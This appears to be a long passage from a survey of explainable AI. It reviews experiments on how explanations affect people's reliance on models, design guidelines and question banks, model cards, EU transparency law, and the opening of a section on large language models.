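Rudin wanted people to use models they could read instead of explanations of black boxes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions with such a model. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model, which used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants could also see the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw only its prediction. Everyone was shown the same flats and nearly all the same predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from the way the model was presented.

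The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a comparison group who saw no model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each flat, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, but they did not follow it more closely than others followed the eight-feature model with hidden weights. On ordinary flats, people with a model were more accurate than people without one but less accurate than the model itself, so they would have done better by following it more closely.

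The last two flats had unusual layouts. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, its prediction was far too high. All the groups with a model overestimated this flat's price, and people who could see the model's weights corrected the error less than those who could not. For the other flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the prediction. The second experiment divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people, and gave much the same results.

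In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model. This let the researchers calculate how far each person moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved a quarter of the way to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.25. The average weight of advice was not significantly higher for the simple, visible model than for the complex, hidden one. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" made no significant difference either. Seeing the model's weights no longer made people worse at correcting its predictions for unusual flats.

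Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had given people so much to read that they overlooked the strange layout, and that making a first estimate had forced them to look at the flat. In the fourth experiment, some people saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who could see the weights were again worse at correcting the price when there was no warning, but the difference was no longer significant when there was one. Giving such warnings requires a second system that recognises unusual cases, and it will miss some.

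Each experiment had only one or two odd flats, and the participants were laypeople paid a fixed fee, so the results do not show how often readable models keep people from noticing mistakes in practice. The researchers themselves used the model's weights to design the misleading flats, after noticing how much it would add for an extra bathroom. Visible weights may therefore help a developer who searches a model for flaws, even if they do not help someone pricing one flat after another.

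### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Developers do not always search for flaws, though. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model trained on 1994 American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five of them had SHAP charts, which show Shapley values. The other six had a generalised additive model, which scores each feature separately and adds up the scores, so a user can see each feature's effect as a curve.

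The researchers built six common problems into the task, drawn from interviews with other data scientists. For instance, they changed the age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, the average in the data, as a developer might do to fill in missing values. This made the predicted income jump at 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. Ten recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, but the average participant identified only 2.5 of the six problems. Even so, they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

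Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, as they should have been. But they were about as willing to deploy it as those who saw the correct charts, and they did not voice suspicions significantly more often. About two thirds of all participants gave the model a high rating for deployment.

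For each type of chart, fewer than 6 per cent of participants could accurately describe what its scores meant. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions. Participants read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, which they found more tiring. Those with more experience of machine learning read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

The study had no group without charts, so it cannot show that the charts made anyone's judgement worse. Survey participants also could not explore the data. The results show that data scientists can find a chart reassuring without understanding it. Some said they trusted the tools partly because the tools were popular and publicly available.

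### Explanations that persuade

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on tasks where people and the model were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The model was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. People in the comparison groups saw the model's answer and its confidence.

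The other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, these were words highlighted by LIME or phrases one of the researchers had selected. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for each answer, because in 2020 no program could write usable ones. To discourage people from copying the model, the researchers paid an extra bonus to anyone who got more than 90 per cent of the reviews right.

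In all three tasks, people working with the model did better than people or the model alone. On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82 per cent right, and people who saw the model's answer and confidence got 89 per cent. Those who also saw LIME's highlights for the predicted answer got 88 per cent. None of the explanations significantly improved on showing the model's answer and confidence in any task.

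On the beer reviews and logic questions, this average combined two opposite effects. Explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its answers in both cases. On the book reviews, however, people with explanations did slightly better even when the model was wrong. Most people could spot the model's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggested that seeing such obvious errors may have made them more careful.

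They also tried an adaptive explanation, which added the evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the model's confidence was low. People accepted fewer of these low-confidence answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting an answer only helps if the person can find a better one, and this method does not help with mistakes that the model makes confidently. Even so, on the beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw adaptive explanations chosen by a researcher found the model's help useful, against 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence.

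*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* made a demanding comparison, because the researchers had adjusted the model's confidence scores to match how often it was right. A person who knows that the model is only 60 per cent sure already has a good reason to check its answer. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports a simpler comparison of no prediction, a prediction alone and a prediction with an explanation. Predictions tended to help, but explanations added no specific benefit.

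These explanations persuade people whether the model is right or wrong, probably in part because they present only the case for its answer. When the model chose the wrong answer to a logic question, the participant read an argument that a researcher had written to support that answer. Highlighted words similarly present the evidence for a prediction.

### Explanations with almost no content

If people treat an explanation as a sign that a system is competent, even an empty one might persuade them. In a psychology experiment from the 1970s, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copying machine. When the request was small, 60 per cent agreed if the researcher gave no reason, and 94 per cent agreed if the researcher mentioned being in a rush. Ninety-three per cent agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing.

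Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried this with a mock-up nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people with an IT background to plan meals for their "mother", who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch and offered two alternatives. Ten people got no explanations, and ten got real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details and how certain its recommendations were. The other ten got placebic explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

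| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood its workings | 2 | 8 | 6 |

With ten people in each group, Eiband and colleagues described the results without testing them for significance. The placebic explanations also had some content. In one, users read that they would reach the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm", and the four people who chose salad in that group said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have responded to this promise rather than simply to being given an explanation. The researchers suggested that future experiments compare real explanations with both placebic ones and none, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of being given any explanation, but few of the experiments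 described here did this.

Other researchers found that bad explanations can lower people's trust in a model. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to work out whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. People given plausible explanations that did not reflect how the model worked were less likely to follow its advice than people given no explanation. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues tested explanations of an image classifier and found that people significantly underestimated its accuracy when the explanations made little sense to them.

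The difference may come from what people could judge for themselves. Anyone can see that a highlighted patch of a photograph is irrelevant, and most people have opinions about songs, but users of the nutrition app could not check its calculations. Neither reaction is ideal. People who reject a good classifier because its explanations look odd rely on it too little, and developers could regain their trust with explanations that look better but are less faithful to how the classifier works.

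### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, thought the problem was more whether people read explanations than what the explanations contained. Checking each explanation takes effort, so people may form a general opinion of the model and follow that opinion by habit. The researchers borrowed a remedy from medicine, the cognitive forcing function, which interrupts quick judgements when someone is about to decide. Hospital examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

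They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and gave the estimated effect on carbohydrates and flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. The researchers tested three designs that gave people a chance to think first:

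- In one, people made their own choice, then saw the advice and could change their minds.
- In another, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.
- In the last, they had to wait 30 seconds while the system appeared to process the photograph.

They compared these designs with no AI and with two ordinary designs that showed the advice and explanation at once. One of the two also showed a note when the system was unsure.

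| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice at once | Thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Designs that made people think first more than tripled the share who chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. The share who followed its wrong suggestion fell from 64 to 48 per cent. But people without any AI did far better on the same meals, so people using these designs still relied on the AI a good deal too much.

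Thinking first also didn't significantly improve accuracy over all the meals. Judging by the two sets of averages, it made people slightly less accurate when the advice was right, at roughly 67 per cent against 72. Designers who make people more sceptical have to expect this, because someone who doesn't know which answers are wrong will also reject some right ones. Whether the added scepticism is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. It may be worthwhile if, for example, accepting a wrong diagnosis is far worse than spending longer on a right one.

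Making people think before they see the advice also takes time. Someone who makes every choice first has already done work that the model might have saved them, and waiting 30 seconds each time would soon become tiresome. Participants found these designs more complex than the ordinary ones. Across all the designs with AI, people who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that judged its product by user satisfaction might choose the design that produced the most overreliance.

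The thinking-first designs helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured participants' need for cognition, or how much they enjoyed mental effort. When the AI was wrong, the designs raised the share of people high in this trait who found the best replacement overall from 2 to 11 per cent. For people low in the trait, the rise from 3 to 6 per cent was not significant. The groups differed much less on the easier step of identifying the ingredient to replace, where success rose from 8 to 29 per cent in the high group and from 9 to 26 per cent in the low group.

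The flat-price experiments had already given some support to this approach. When participants made an estimate before seeing the model, visible weights no longer put them at a disadvantage, although the researchers had added that step only to measure the weight of advice.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they would gain by being right, so overreliance is not simply a habit. They also argued that explanations in earlier experiments had not made checking any easier. Reading an argument about a logic question, for example, takes about as much effort as thinking about the question.

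Their argument can be put in a simplified form. Let q be the chance that the model is wrong, v the value of a right answer and c the cost of checking, in the same units as v. If a check always leads to the right answer, it is worth making when

q × v > c

An explanation can reduce overreliance by making the AI's answer easier to check. It will do little if the answer was already easy to check, because people would have checked it anyway, or if the explanation is itself hard to follow.

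To test this, the researchers ran five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone. In some groups, a highlighted line showed the system's path, which went through a wall when the suggested exit was wrong. People who saw the line could check the suggestion by looking for a place where the line crossed a wall, while the others had to solve the maze to check it.

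The line made no difference to overreliance on small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, as the researchers had predicted. It also had no measurable effect on 25 by 25 mazes, where they had expected it to help. On 50 by 50 mazes, the line led people to accept fewer wrong answers and made them more accurate overall. Few earlier experiments had found such benefits from any explanation.

When the researchers replaced the line with written directions such as "left, up, right", the benefit disappeared. The directions described the same path, but people had to trace them through the maze one step at a time. In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

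In another study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. By the simplified formula, with q at 0.2, checking is worth up to 10 cents when the reward is 50 cents, and up to 0.2 cents when it is one cent. In the last study, people chose between a maze with an explanation and the same maze without one for more pay. They gave up more pay for the explanation when the maze was larger, and more for highlighted lines than for written directions.

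This is good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance without deliberately slowing people down, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The line revealed every mistake, and Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledged that real explanations are seldom so good. A list of Shapley values, for instance, does not show whether the prediction is correct. The stakes were also low, and some participants enjoyed the puzzles, which may have made them more willing to check.

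In practice, a program that can turn the line blue where it crosses a wall has already detected the mistake, and could reject the path without asking a person to check it. People are more useful when checking requires information the program doesn't have. For example, a doctor who knew how hospitals treat patients with asthma could spot the flaw in the pneumonia model that Lipton described. It is much harder to produce an explanation that quickly reveals that kind of mistake than to draw a line through a maze.

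The other ways of changing the balance also have drawbacks. Rewards for accuracy cost money, and professionals may already have strong reasons to be right but too little time. Designers can rarely make a task harder just to make its explanations worth reading, and would have little reason to.

### Combining person and model across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments. They compared people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On average, the combination did worse, with a Hedges' g (the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation) of −0.23 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, this is a loss of 2.3 points.

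*AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a self-updating version of this meta-analysis. AI agents search for new experiments, screen them and extract the results, following a plan that the researchers registered in advance. As of October 2026, the average in experiments that also tested AI alone was −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. This interval overlaps a good deal with the earlier one, so the result does not establish that combinations of people and AI have got worse. But with two more years of experiments and stronger models, combinations still do not outperform the better of the two alone, on average.

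A person and a model together can fall short of this standard and still be useful. Bansal and colleagues report that in the first flat-price experiment, people's estimates were off by an average of about $331,000 without the model and $232,000 with it. The model's own error was $200,000. A company that cannot let a model decide alone, for legal or ethical reasons, would gain a lot by giving staff the model.

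The two meta-analyses cover all kinds of joint work and do not isolate the effect of explanations. Rong and colleagues looked at that effect and found mixed results for trust, joint performance and objective tests of understanding. The results were more favourable when researchers asked people whether they felt they understood the model. This fits the experiments on charts and placebic explanations, in which people felt more confident than their knowledge justified.

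The relative skill of person and model explains part of the variation. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One possible reason is that a person improves on the model only by rejecting more wrong answers than right ones. If the model is right on 80 of 100 questions, there are 20 mistakes to catch. If it is right on 98, there are two, and a person who catches both but also rejects three right answers lowers the score to 97. As models improve, people have to be more selective about when to intervene, and a general increase in scepticism does more harm.

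A model's high average accuracy also matters less if the model and the person fail on different questions, because each can then correct the other's mistakes. If they make identical mistakes, even good explanations can't help them do this. Bansal and colleagues found that the beer reviews and logic questions included many that people found hard and the model got right, and some that people found easy and the model got wrong. The book reviews included fewer such cases, and people gained less from the model's help there, although it was as accurate as on the beer reviews.

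Whether an explanation can reveal a mistake depends on the task. People can compare a suggested path with the maze, or look at a meal and see that the AI has missed the potatoes. But when an AI predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, nobody can check the answer at the time of the decision. An explanation may still expose a mistyped criminal record or a feature that the court should not use. If the inputs are correct and the reasons are plausible, however, the explanation does not help the judge spot a wrong prediction, and it may make the judge more inclined to accept it.

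## From users' questions to design guidelines and product tools, from 2019

By 2019, widely used products relied on learned models to sort email, plan routes and suggest songs, and designers had to decide what to tell users about these models. Advice was scattered across many fields, and Saleema Amershi, who had earlier worked on ModelTracker, said in Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* that designers had no unified set of guidelines for AI systems. Microsoft, Google and Apple all published guidelines around this time, and HCI researchers began interviewing people who built AI products about what their users wanted to know.

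### Microsoft's 18 guidelines

Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, collected 168 recommendations from research papers, articles and companies' own guidelines. They grouped these into 35 concepts, then dropped any that were too vague to design for (such as "build trust"), applied to only one kind of system or had nothing specific to do with AI. That left 20. Eleven members of the team looked for examples of each in 13 products and features, and then merged, split and removed guidelines until they had 18. Six of these show how the list treats explanation, correction and control, with examples that designers later found in products:

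- Make clear why the system did what it did. A navigation app stated that it had chosen the fastest route.
- Make clear how well the system can do what it can do. A music service introduced its suggestions with "we think you'll like".
- Support efficient correction. A voice assistant displayed the reminder it had just created, and the user could tap to edit it.
- Scope services when in doubt. A phone keyboard offered three or four words instead of completing the word itself.
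- Convey the consequences of user actions. A social network told users that hiding an advert would affect which adverts they saw later.
- Provide global controls. A photo app let users turn on location history so that it could group pictures by place.

Eric Horvitz co-wrote the guidelines, and eight of them correspond to principles in his 1999 paper. The team left out his rule for weighing the benefits and drawbacks of acting, because engineers apply it inside the model and a designer cannot check it by looking at the interface.

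The main test involved 49 HCI practitioners and 20 popular products, two from each of ten categories. Each practitioner examined one product for cases where it followed or broke a guideline. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the researchers counted 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. The guideline on explaining why the system did what it did was among those broken most often. One participant could find no reason for a song recommendation, and another complained that a navigation app called a route the best without giving the criterion.

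This showed that designers could recognise the guidelines in many kinds of product, but not that people were better off with products that followed them. This limitation matters most for explanations, which can also persuade people to accept wrong answers. A designer inspecting an app can see whether it gives a reason, but usually cannot tell whether that reason accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

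### The question bank

*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) proposed that designers decide what to explain by starting from the questions users ask. It sorted these questions into nine types. Four came from Lim and Dey's list: "why", "why not", "what if" and "how does it work". Liao and colleagues added two that newer algorithms could answer: what would have to change to get a different result, and what could change without affecting it. The other three covered the training data, the output and the model's performance.

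They then interviewed 20 design and user-experience practitioners at IBM, who worked on AI products for medicine, sales, supply chains and other fields. Only 37.5 per cent of the products explained individual decisions. The interviews produced 170 questions that users had asked or might ask, and the bank covered 124 of them. Some of the others were about how the system would change over time and what other people's experience of it had been.

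Questions about why a system had given a particular result came up for every product, often when the result was surprising. One practitioner found LIME unsatisfying for a clothing forecast because it could attribute poor expected sales to a boot cut but could not show whether a skinny cut would have sold better. In another example, a supply chain manager needed to know why a delivery would be late, because a phone call might fix a small problem, whereas nobody could do anything about bad weather.

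Questions about performance ranked near the bottom, partly because practitioners doubted that users could do much with a confidence score. "What if" questions were also rare, but users may not ask for something they have never seen a product do. The practitioners were speaking for their users, and all worked for one company. The interviews are better evidence of the range of questions than of how often users ask each one.

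Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, developed the question bank into a design procedure. Designers collect users' questions and their reasons for asking, then group and rank the questions. Designers and engineers match each group to a technique, then repeatedly revise the design and check it against those reasons.

A team building a system to predict unplanned hospital admissions tried the procedure with nine doctors and research nurses, who produced 54 questions. One participant wanted to know a patient's main risk factors, whether she could adjust the patient's care to lower the risk, and which medical conditions the patients in the training data had. She could have answered only the first question from a single chart of important features. Liao and colleagues used the case to illustrate the procedure, not to measure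 whether the finished system improved care.

### One refused loan, nine questions

An invented example shows how the answers differ. Suppose a bank scores applicants with the formula

score = 18 + 0.8 × income in thousands of dollars + 2 × years in current job − 10 × missed payments

and approves a loan at 50 points or more. Someone who earns $40,000, has spent three years in the job and has missed one payment scores 18 + 32 + 6 − 10 = 46, so the bank refuses. The average applicant earns $50,000, has spent five years in the job and has missed 0.2 payments, which gives a score of 66. The techniques below come from the 2021 guide. For the last two questions it suggests documents such as datasheets, which describe training data, and model cards, which describe a model and its intended uses.

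| Question | Answer | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model work? | Income and years in the job raise the score; missed payments lower it | Overall feature importance, or rules |
| Why did the bank refuse? | Compared with the average applicant, income costs 8 points, years in the job 4 and the missed payment 8 | Feature attribution, such as LIME or SHAP |
| Why did it not approve? | Without the missed payment, the score would have been 56 | Contrastive explanation, or a typical approved applicant |
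| What would get the loan approved? | $5,000 more income, or two more years in the job | Counterfactual explanation |
| What could change without altering the result? | Any income below $45,000 | Rules that guarantee the result |
| What if I wait a year? | The score rises to 48, still a refusal | What-If Tool |
| How good is the model? | How often its predictions about repayment are right | Accuracy and uncertainty measures |
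| What did it learn from? | Which past loans, and whether they include people like me | Datasheet |
| What is the score for? | Whether it decides the case or only advises a loan officer | Model card |

The attributions add up to the 20 points that separate this applicant from the average one, but they do not tell the applicant that only four more points are needed. The counterfactual does. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, define it as the solution to this problem, where x is the real applicant, c an altered one, f the model's decision and d a measure of distance:

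minimise d(x, c) subject to f(c) ≠ f(x)

The designer has to choose d, which here means deciding how many dollars of income count as much as a year in the job. The designer also has to specify which features may change. Otherwise the algorithm may recommend something the applicant can't do, such as undoing a missed payment from last year. If the bank retrains its model, an applicant who returns with another $5,000 of income may still not get the loan.

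Other people would start with different questions. A loan officer who suspects a typing error would look at the attributions, and a regulator worried about discrimination would ask about the data and the error rates for different groups.

### Explanations that stayed inside the company

In practice, few of these answers reached applicants. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not use explanation tools, and most of them struggled to work out why a model performed poorly. The other 30 described how their organisations used explanations. The most common method was feature attribution, usually with Shapley values, and the most common audience was machine learning engineers. Of the eight uses in the paper's table, five served engineers, three served staff such as loan officers and content moderators, and none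 served the people affected by the decisions.

One company explained credit-risk models for banks. Before launch, risk analysts reviewed the Shapley values to check that the model relied on the features a person would use. An explanation could be that age accounted for 55 per cent of the decision. Loan officers could see these explanations, and the company hoped to start showing them to applicants.

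Bhatt and colleagues found several reasons for this. Explanations often conflicted with what experts believed, because models pick up correlations that have no causal basis. For example, a model meant to detect raised cheeks relied on the mouth, since people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. An engineer can use that discovery to improve the model, but a customer can do little with it. Some methods were also too slow, including one that an insurer wanted to use to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. That method also kept picking out the same few unusual drivers for everyone. Some explanations could leak private data, and many organisations had not worked out what they wanted an explanation for.

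Most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI. They were probably more interested in transparency than most companies, so their lack of explanations for outsiders suggests that such explanations were at least as rare elsewhere.

### Showing what colleagues did

Users need some information that the model doesn't contain. In 2021, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, in *Expanding Explainability*, proposed "social transparency", which means showing users how other people have used a system's advice. Alongside each recommendation, the user sees who received earlier ones, what they did, when and why, and what happened as a result. The researchers arrived at this list in workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies.

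They tried the idea on 29 people who used or developed AI systems. Each played a salesperson quoting a price to a client. A mocked-up AI system recommended $100 and listed the factors behind this, such as cost and sales targets. Participants first quoted $110.70 on average. They then saw how many colleagues had received a recommendation and how many had sold at that price, followed by three colleagues' records and comments. Twenty-six of the 29 lowered their price, and the average fell to $73.80.

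Participants gave good reasons for wanting this information. One seller pointed out that no machine could be expected to know about a client's loyalties or internal projects. But the client was fictional, so there was no right price. The researchers had also written the colleagues' records, and there was no comparison group. The study shows that colleagues' experience can sway people strongly, but not whether it improves their decisions. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged that people may follow the crowd or defer to authority, so a display like this could also spread one colleague's mistake.

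The proposal does not require any change to the model. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) restated it for the era of large language models. The proposal is part of a wider programme, human-centred explainable AI (HCXAI), which starts from who needs an explanation and why. Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues (2021) organised a CHI workshop for this programme, *Operationalizing Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable AI*.

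### Model cards

People outside a company usually cannot interview its engineers or open its dashboards. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and others at Google proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a model and describes its intended uses, performance and limitations. Some of them later moved to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and the site made the card a standard file on a model's page.

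Cards have since become common there. According to *What's documented in AI?* (2024), 42.8 per cent of the site's 74,970 models had one in October 2022. These models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads, so most models without cards were little used. By 2025, when the site had about two million models, the share with cards was 67 per cent, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). The median card was only about 238 words long, though, and one had just 11 characters.

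In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2 per cent included information about safety. Much of this information was too general to use. A card might include a warning that the model could generate harmful content, but no description of any test or the conditions under which the model had failed. Many cards also omitted whether developers had trained the model on another model's outputs, so users could not tell where the model's behaviour came from.

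How much a model card covered depended on the developer and had almost no relation to the number of downloads. Cards from Meta and Google mentioned safety topics more than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. Chae and colleagues measured coverage by counting keywords, which can show that a card mentions a risk but not whether the information about it is useful.

In a sample of 100 model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that more than 90 per cent described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 20 per cent covered interpretability. Such cards suit developers who download a model and want to know whether it will run and how well it performs. Someone refused a loan would learn little from them, even if they knew which model the bank had used.

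### What European law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Its binding articles do not mention a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The closest wording is in a recital, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties. Legal scholars therefore disagreed about whether people could demand the reasons for the decision in their own case or only a general description of the system.

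In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice settled much of this in a case about a woman in Austria who could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient, which is close to the counterfactual in the loan example.

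The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and must supply instructions that describe accuracy and limitations. They must also design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand those limitations, guard against relying on the output too much, and override or stop the system. An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). A separate article of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them.

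In *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021) contrasted this legal view of explanation with a practical one focused on helping people use a system better. They thought the legal view often lacked detail on how to benefit users. The duty of human oversight has the same problem, because it relies on people noticing when a system is wrong, which participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment often failed to do. A company could provide clear instructions and a stop button, but its staff might still seldom press the button at the right moment.

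### Whether any of this changed products

The evidence that guidelines change products is mostly indirect. A direct test would repeat the 2019 inspection on current versions of the same products and compare companies that adopted the guidelines with similar ones that did not. Without that comparison, a fall in the number of broken guidelines would be hard to interpret, because products change for many other reasons.

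*Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC, Der Spiegel and the Los Angeles Times. Seven of the organisations personalised their recommendations. None reported using explanation algorithms for any purpose, although one interviewee thought that engineers on the team might be using them on their own initiative. To find out why a recommendation had gone wrong, engineers typically picked a few users and checked their reading histories by hand.

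Many interviewees doubted that readers wanted explanations. One said that in the first year after launch, only one person, a student, had asked how the recommender worked. Another thought explanations would not set the company apart from competitors. The same interviewee recalled that news sites had tried giving readers full control over recommendations, but dropped the idea because it made it harder for editors to promote important stories. Small teams also had more urgent work, such as repairing data systems. Some interviewees were open to adding labels like "because you read", and one organisation already showed simple reasons based on the reader's area.

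Three organisations had dashboards that showed editors what the recommender was doing. At one organisation, the recommender had linked an article about arson attacks at a synagogue to one about Holocaust Memorial Day, and editors objected that the link might be inappropriate. Staff there said showing recommendations to editors was a good way to catch such pairings. The editors could judge the link without knowing how the algorithm had made it, and the engineers could then write a rule against it.

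As in Bhatt and colleagues' study seven years earlier, the tools for understanding models mainly served people inside the organisation. The two studies cover different industries, so they cannot show a trend, and a poor news recommendation does less harm than a wrongly refused loan. Model cards have spread further, perhaps because Hugging Face built them into the page where developers publish their models. But counting cards is far easier than checking their contents, and a count includes short, vague cards along with thorough ones.

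## Language models and agents that explain themselves in words, from 2022

A large language model predicts the next token from the text before it. With enough parameters and training text, it can do thousands of jobs, including translating, summarising, answering questions and writing programs. The bank in the loan example can look up every weight in its single-purpose model, but many of the companies that build products on a large language model have never seen its weights. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, millions of people began using such a model by typing to it. They control it by describing what they want, and if they ask why it gave an answer, it writes an explanation.

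### Who needs to know what

Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, planned a research programme for this situation. They define transparency as enabling people to form an appropriate understanding of what a system can do, where it fails, how it works and how to control it. People need this understanding for different purposes:

| Who | What they need to understand | Why |
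|---|---|---|
| The model's developers | Its behaviour on many kinds of task | To debug it and decide whether to release it |
| People building products on it | Its abilities and limits | To decide where to use it and how to adapt it |
| End users | How the product behaves | To control it and rely on it only when they should |
| People affected by its output | Their options for recourse | To contest what it produced |
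| Regulators and auditors | How the company developed it and how it works | To oversee it |

Some of these people never use the model themselves. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of patients whose doctor uses a language model to take clinical notes.

Meeting these needs is harder than it was for a credit model. Not even the company that trained a language model can list everything it can do, so even the basic entries on a model card are difficult to fill in. The same prompt can produce different answers, and the provider may update the model without giving details. The product may also contain a search engine, filters and other models, and a change to any of these can change what the user sees.

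People outside the company that runs a language model can often only send it text and read the reply through the company's interface. They cannot compute gradients or record activations, so they cannot use many of the methods and tools built since 2015. LIME needs neither, but it explains a single score, and a page of generated text has no obvious one.

Researchers' access to models has improved since 2023. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Weights alone do not reveal a model's training data, but Young describes two of the 12, the OLMo models from the research institute AI2, as fully open, meaning that their developers also published the training data and code.

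Liao and Vaughan distinguish knowing what a system can do (functional understanding) from knowing how it does it (mechanistic understanding). In a study they ran with others, people using code generators mainly wanted explanations that would help them write better prompts, and had less use for explanations of how the model had produced a particular line. However, the list of needs in Liao and Vaughan's roadmap comes largely from research on smaller models, and they present much of it as open questions.

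### Prompting as control

A prompt is the text a user gives the model, including instructions, examples and any document to work on. Editing the prompt changes the output without changing the model's parameters, so the user doesn't have to wait for retraining. That wait was one of the obstacles that stopped interactive machine learning from working with large neural networks. Another obstacle is that users still have nothing like EluciDebug's list of words and bars to show what an edit will do.

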